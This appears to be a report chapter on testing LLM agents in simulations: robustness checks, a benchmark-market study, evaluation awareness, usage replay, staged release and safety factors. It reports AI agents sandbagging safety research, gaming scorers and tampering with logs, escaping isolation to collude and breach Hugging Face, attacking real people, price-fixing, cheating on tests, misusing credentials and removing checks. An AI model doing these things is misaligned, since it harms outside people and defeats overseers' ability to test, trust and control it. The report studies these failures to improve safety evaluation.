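As with the accuracy of a rule-based model, the shop should decide in advance how large a difference would count against the claim. Ye and colleagues propose an "audit card" for recording such decisions, which separates changes that ought to affect the result from changes that ought not to. A stronger claim should be tested against more of these changes. In their opinion network, for example, 46% of contacts were between agents on the same side when the starting network mixed opinions well, and 54% when it was more clustered. Researchers can use that difference to learn where the finding applies. But if the result changes when the prompt is written in bullet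 points instead of prose, the finding depends on how somebody wrote the prompt.

Such checks are affordable for small simulations. Testing every combination of three formats, four models and 30 seeds takes 360 runs. A ten-round game between two agents takes 20 decisions, so at a tenth of a cent per decision, all 360 runs cost about $7. The same checks on one of Emergence AI's September towns, at roughly $6,000 a run, would cost more than $2 million. A modeller who intends to make strong claims therefore has a good reason to keep the simulation small.

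### The protocol in practice

Dave and colleagues took several of these steps in a simulation of the market for AI models. LLM agents play six developers, a regulator and four kinds of funder. The customers are divided into 51 groups and follow written rules, so no language model has to represent a large and varied population. Each run covers 40 monthly rounds.

The researchers simulated what happens when the makers of benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, keep their questions secret. Secrecy, which prevents developers from training on the questions, narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on ten of 13 benchmarks but widened it on three.

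The explanation is an assumption that secret questions weight a model's abilities slightly differently from public ones. Suppose a model scores 0.5 for knowledge and 0.7 for reasoning, and a medical benchmark gives 65% of its weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning. The overall score is 0.57. If the secret version weights the two equally, the score rises to 0.60, even though the model hasn't improved and users are no happier with it.

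To check this result, Dave and colleagues replaced the LLM agents with rule-based ones and ran 50 seeds per condition, compared with ten for the LLM agents. The two versions agreed on the direction of the change for 12 of the 13 benchmarks, and both changes were small on the other. They also kept the questions secret without changing the weights. Each of three benchmark gaps then widened in 40–70% of runs, about what chance would produce, whereas all three had widened in all ten LLM runs with changed weights. This is good evidence that the weights cause the effect. Runs with two other language models also supported the result, but with only three seeds each.

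The agreement between the rule-based and language-model versions is less impressive than it sounds, because both calculate scores in the same way. Rescoring the developers' final abilities with the secret weights gave the right direction for all 13 benchmarks. The simulation was still necessary, because rescoring their starting abilities gave the wrong direction for three. But the language model contributed little, since rule-based developers produced nearly the same result.

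Another check, which changed the benchmarks available at the start, narrowed the claim. In the rule-based runs, the gap for following instructions always widened, but the gaps for medical and legal reasoning never did. Whether secrecy makes a given benchmark worse therefore depends partly on what else developers are competing on.

Dave and colleagues could not carry out the protocol's first step, replicating a known result, because no real market has kept its benchmarks the same and changed only their secrecy. They therefore present their findings as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards and say that the simulation does not predict how any real market will behave.

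They also ran a small comparison on a different question, about benchmark makers that charge developers for submissions. The versions with rule-based and LLM developers gave opposite results on whether the market became more or less concentrated. The simulations alone can't show which kind of developer is more realistic, so a modeller would need evidence of how real developers respond to such fees.

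## When the simulated agent is the system to be deployed

A company can put its own AI agents into a simulation instead of building stand-ins for them. A retailer that plans to let LLM agents order its stock and set its prices can run those agents in a simulated shop, with the same language model, prompts and tools that it will use in the real one. Nobody has to guess the agents' rules or fit a formula to their decisions. If a certain sales report would lead the pricing agent to raise prices by 250%, the agent will probably do the same in a simulation that includes such a report.

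Even when a simulation uses the same agents that a company plans to deploy, its result can be wrong. The company may change the agents after the test, or they may meet other agents that the test didn't include. They may also remember events from the simulation, suspect that they are being tested, or communicate in ways that the simulation leaves out.

### Every change makes a new agent

An LLM agent's behaviour depends on the language model, the prompt, the tools, any stored memories and the program that turns replies into actions. Changing any of these produces an untested agent, and a small change can have a large effect, as when a bullet list made agents stop cooperating. In Wang and Saxena's market, agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna ignored price changes until a sentence in each prompt assigned the agent one of the five investor personalities. With 400 agents, the smaller outside sale had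 never caused a crash without these personalities, but it caused one in every run with them, because the "momentum traders" sold as the price fell.

New versions of a model can also behave worse than old ones. Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses. NeuronFeed reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. With only 12 runs per model, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to price-fixing.

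A sensible-looking instruction can also make a problem worse. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when coding tasks were framed as research on AI capabilities, but only 10% when matching tasks were framed as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had no such gap. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. A company could easily add that instruction as a precaution and see no reason to repeat its tests.

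Test results therefore apply only to the configuration that was tested. The company can rerun a fixed set of scenarios after each change, but it needs about 1,100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%. Agents with lasting memory also change without anyone editing them. After a month of real messages, the retailer's pricing agent may no longer behave like the copy that started the simulation with an empty memory.

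### Agents from other organisations

The retailer's agents will deal with agents the retailer doesn't control, such as a wholesaler's sales agent or a rival's pricing agent. Reid and colleagues leave these out of their 2025 report but expect them to bring new risks, because the agents' goals may conflict.

The easiest substitute is to fill the outside roles with more copies of the retailer's own model, but this can mislead in either direction. Identical agents may cooperate unusually easily; Keppo and colleagues found that most of the differences they introduced between sellers lowered prices. But copies of a well-behaved model never meet a badly behaved one. When Andon Labs had three models compete, Fable 5 was the only one to initiate price-fixing, according to NeuronFeed. A company that tested Opus 4.8 only against copies of itself wouldn't have learned how it responds when Fable 5 proposes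 fixing prices.

The retailer could instead try several outside agents. Three outside roles with ten plausible designs each give 1,000 combinations, or 20,000 runs at 20 seeds per combination. A random sample of these would be affordable, but the agents the retailer eventually deals with may not resemble any of the designs, and their owners can change them without telling anyone. A regulator or trade association could help by hosting a shared test to which each company connects its agent without revealing the prompt.

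### When the model remembers how it ended

Replaying a past event is a standard way to check a simulation, because the modeller knows how the event ended. But a language model's training data may also include the outcome. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House and an injury to Barack Obama. US shares lost about $136 billion within minutes, then recovered.

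Wang and Saxena showed this tweet to their three trading models. With the original wording, Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 28% of decisions. In 98 of the 116 replies where it didn't sell, it named the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When Wang and Saxena replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of decisions, and 300 Gemini agents crashed the simulated market in every run. Someone who replayed only the original tweet would have concluded that Gemini usually resists false news.

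Memory may not explain the whole difference. Obama left office in 2017, so even a model that had never read about the hack would have reason to doubt the original tweet. But a new hoax would probably contain neither clue, so the edited version is the better test.

Models can also remember solutions. Compagna (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 real security flaws that programmers had already fixed. Clauday's *Endor Labs Tested Fable 5 on Real Security Work* reports that the model cheated on 38 of them, almost always by reproducing the published fix from its training data. Its score on those tasks would be weak evidence of how it handles a new flaw.

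To keep the agents from knowing how a replayed event ended, a modeller can change the names, dates and figures, choose an event more recent than the model's training data, or use unpublished records. If the agents can search the web, the modeller also has to block reports of what happened next. It is useful to ask the model beforehand how the event ended, but a model that fails to recall the event when asked may still recognise it from details in the replay. Editing the event could also make the agents suspect a test, for example if a share price doesn't fit the supposed date.

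### Evaluation awareness

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises or suspects that it is being tested and is not in real use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines new models before release, including with alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure does not show how often the model concluded that it was being tested, or whether it then behaved differently.

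Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses a single task and an unusually obvious clue. The model may also have suspected a test without the added line, in which case its behaviour in testing and in real use would differ by more than these figures show.

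Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a Spanish-language report, describes contrary evidence from an OpenAI study. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations from real programming sessions. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57–84% of test cases and 5–24% of real ones.

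The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have affected how often they succeeded. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. This comparison is not conclusive, since the cases in which models guessed correctly may also have been easier. The test cases also matched the real ones only approximately.

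A test that gets the rate wrong can still be useful for choosing between models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which discusses the same study, reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use.

It is unclear whether awareness of being tested makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse. During Anthropic's audit, an investigator used tools that read a model's internal state, and a judge model scored the results. The readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

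A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose an agent causes harm in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 96% of simulated runs but only 10% of the time in real use. The failure rates are then

simulation: 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4%

real use: 0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 10% = 9.1%.

The simulation understates the danger by a factor of nearly seven. If suspicion makes the agent worse, so that the 1% and 10% rates are swapped, the simulation overstates the danger, with a rate of 9.6% compared with 1.9% in real use.

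Counting only the runs without signs of suspicion doesn't solve this. About 40 of 1,000 runs would remain, and even if none of them failed, the 3/n bound would still allow a failure rate of 7.5%. An agent can also suspect a test without writing so. It is better to run the same scenarios with and without an added clue, as peralice did, and measure how much the harm changes. In a simulation with many copies of one model, the copies are likely to notice the same artificial details, and one that becomes suspicious can tell the others. A whole fleet might therefore behave well in the simulation because its agents suspect a test, which they would no longer do in real use.

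Some models use the simulation as an excuse. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs' account of its own tests, describes a model that called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then did it anyway. It also reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers weren't real. Dismissing such behaviour on the grounds that people also do things in video games that they would never do in life assumes that the model can tell when it is in a simulation.

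In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated.

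Newer models behaved better in this situation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test.

### Channels outside the model

The modeller sets a simulation's boundary by deciding which agents can communicate, what they can change and where their actions stop having effects. If the agents can do more than the modeller thinks, the simulation leaves out part of the system, and running the test can cause harm.

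In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. They coordinated for several days and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their finding that the agents worked together to make the test's scoring program accept invalid solutions and tried to tamper with logs.

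In a branching model of the intended design, an idea cannot spread from one of these agents to another. With a shared board, each agent can reach 1,199 others, so an idea can spread widely even if only one reader in 1,000 adopts it. A wrong assumption about the boundaries between agents can therefore matter far more than an error in the estimated chance of adoption.

Modellers can't list every channel between the agents in advance, but they can add a link between all the agents, without explaining how it might arise, and check whether a harmless system becomes dangerous. They can also keep the simulation's records, which they rely on to detect failures, where the agents can't alter them.

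OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that developers should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and now has teams of its strongest models test the boundary by trying to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These tests can reveal gaps, but a more capable model might still find one that the teams missed.

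### Replaying real usage

One way to make a test less artificial is to build it from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
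3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds.
4. After release, make the same counts on real conversations and compare them with the forecast.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right in 7 of 13. But many rates hardly changed between releases, and for GPT-5.4 the method's forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

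The method greatly reduces the clues that a model is in a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and 99–100% of those from traditional tests. However, OpenAI warns that a situation that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because a new model may give a command that the old one never tried. Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the computer's response, using a copy of the original code and records of earlier commands. A judge model then had to pick the real session from a pair. When the simulator didn't have the code and records, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were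 guessing.

The method's main weakness for finding system-level failures is that it replays each conversation separately and stops after one reply, so the rest of the world doesn't respond to what the new model does. Two pricing agents might both look harmless in this test even if they would start a price war after ten exchanges.

### Simulated users on the real platform

In 2020, John Ahlgren, Mark Harman and colleagues at Facebook described another way to avoid an artificial environment. In their simulation, WW, bots acted as users on Facebook's real software, isolated from the real users. Some bots could play scammers and others their targets, so engineers could check whether a proposed change to the platform made scams harder. The bots followed written rules or learned by trial and error.

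WW ran on the real software, so it could reveal failures that depended on bugs or forgotten features that a simplified copy would probably leave out. But its predictions still depended on whether the bots behaved like people, and its safety depended on keeping the bots away from real accounts. The July 2026 incidents suggest that this isolation is harder to guarantee with today's agents than it was with Facebook's bots.

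By 2026, laboratories were using language models to search for failures in the language models they were testing. OpenAI gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to look for situations where a model misbehaves. An auditor changes the task or its surroundings, observes the model's response and adapts its next attempt. These audits have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented records to replace lost ones. The retailer could similarly test an isolated copy of its ordering software with an auditor that plays difficult customers and suppliers. As with adaptive stress testing, the results would show which failures can happen but not how often they do.

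### Staged release

A staged release gradually replaces the simulated world with the real one. OpenAI's stages are research in isolated environments, practical use by its own employees, and release to outside users, with a safety review between stages. In a limited release, the agents interact with real customers and other companies' real software. They may also encounter fewer signs that they are being tested.

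The drawback is that success at one size may not carry over to the next. In the blackout model, when 40% of encounters with dark signals trigger a request, fleets of 200 and 300 robotaxis have little trouble, but a fleet of 400 has about 100 cars stopped at any moment. Three successful stages on ordinary days would reveal even less, because the cars would rarely meet a dark signal.

Simulation and staged release therefore work best together. Before each stage, the company can use the simulation to predict measurements such as the number of requests per car and the time each answer takes. If real use differs from the prediction, the company has a reason to find out why before adding more agents. Without a prediction, it might mistake a slight rise in waiting times for ordinary variation even though the system is already near its limit.

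### How large should a safety factor be?

Reid and colleagues' safety factor multiplies the simulated failure rate to allow for the errors that remain. Suppose the retailer's agents cause a serious stock failure in 0.4% of simulated weeks, and the retailer can accept a rate of 5%. A factor of five gives an estimate of 2%, so the deployment can go ahead, but a factor of 20 gives 8%, so the retailer should stop. The simulation provides no basis for choosing between these factors.

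Bridge engineers can base their safety factors on long records of how materials and loads vary. The closest equivalent for AI agents is a record of past forecasts. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, but a safety factor of five would not have covered all of their errors. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, which a factor of five would have raised to 8.5, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they may be able to fix. Their forecasts also covered single replies in ordinary chats, so they provide little evidence about the errors to expect in a simulation of many interacting agents.

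Multiplying the test's failure rate by a factor can also make the estimate worse. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, the models failed more often in the test than in real use, so a factor above one would have moved the estimate further from the real rate.

Where failures spread between agents, it is safer to apply the factor to an uncertain setting and rerun the simulation than to multiply the result. In the branching model's first example, each recipient adopts the error with probability 0.2 and the average cascade affects five agents. If the true probability might be 50% higher, multiplying the result by 1.5 gives 7.5 agents. But if the modeller raises the probability to 0.3, the error can spread through most of a large network. The retailer would still have to decide how far to raise the probability. It could measure that in its agents' message logs, but it has no comparable record of system-wide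 failures.
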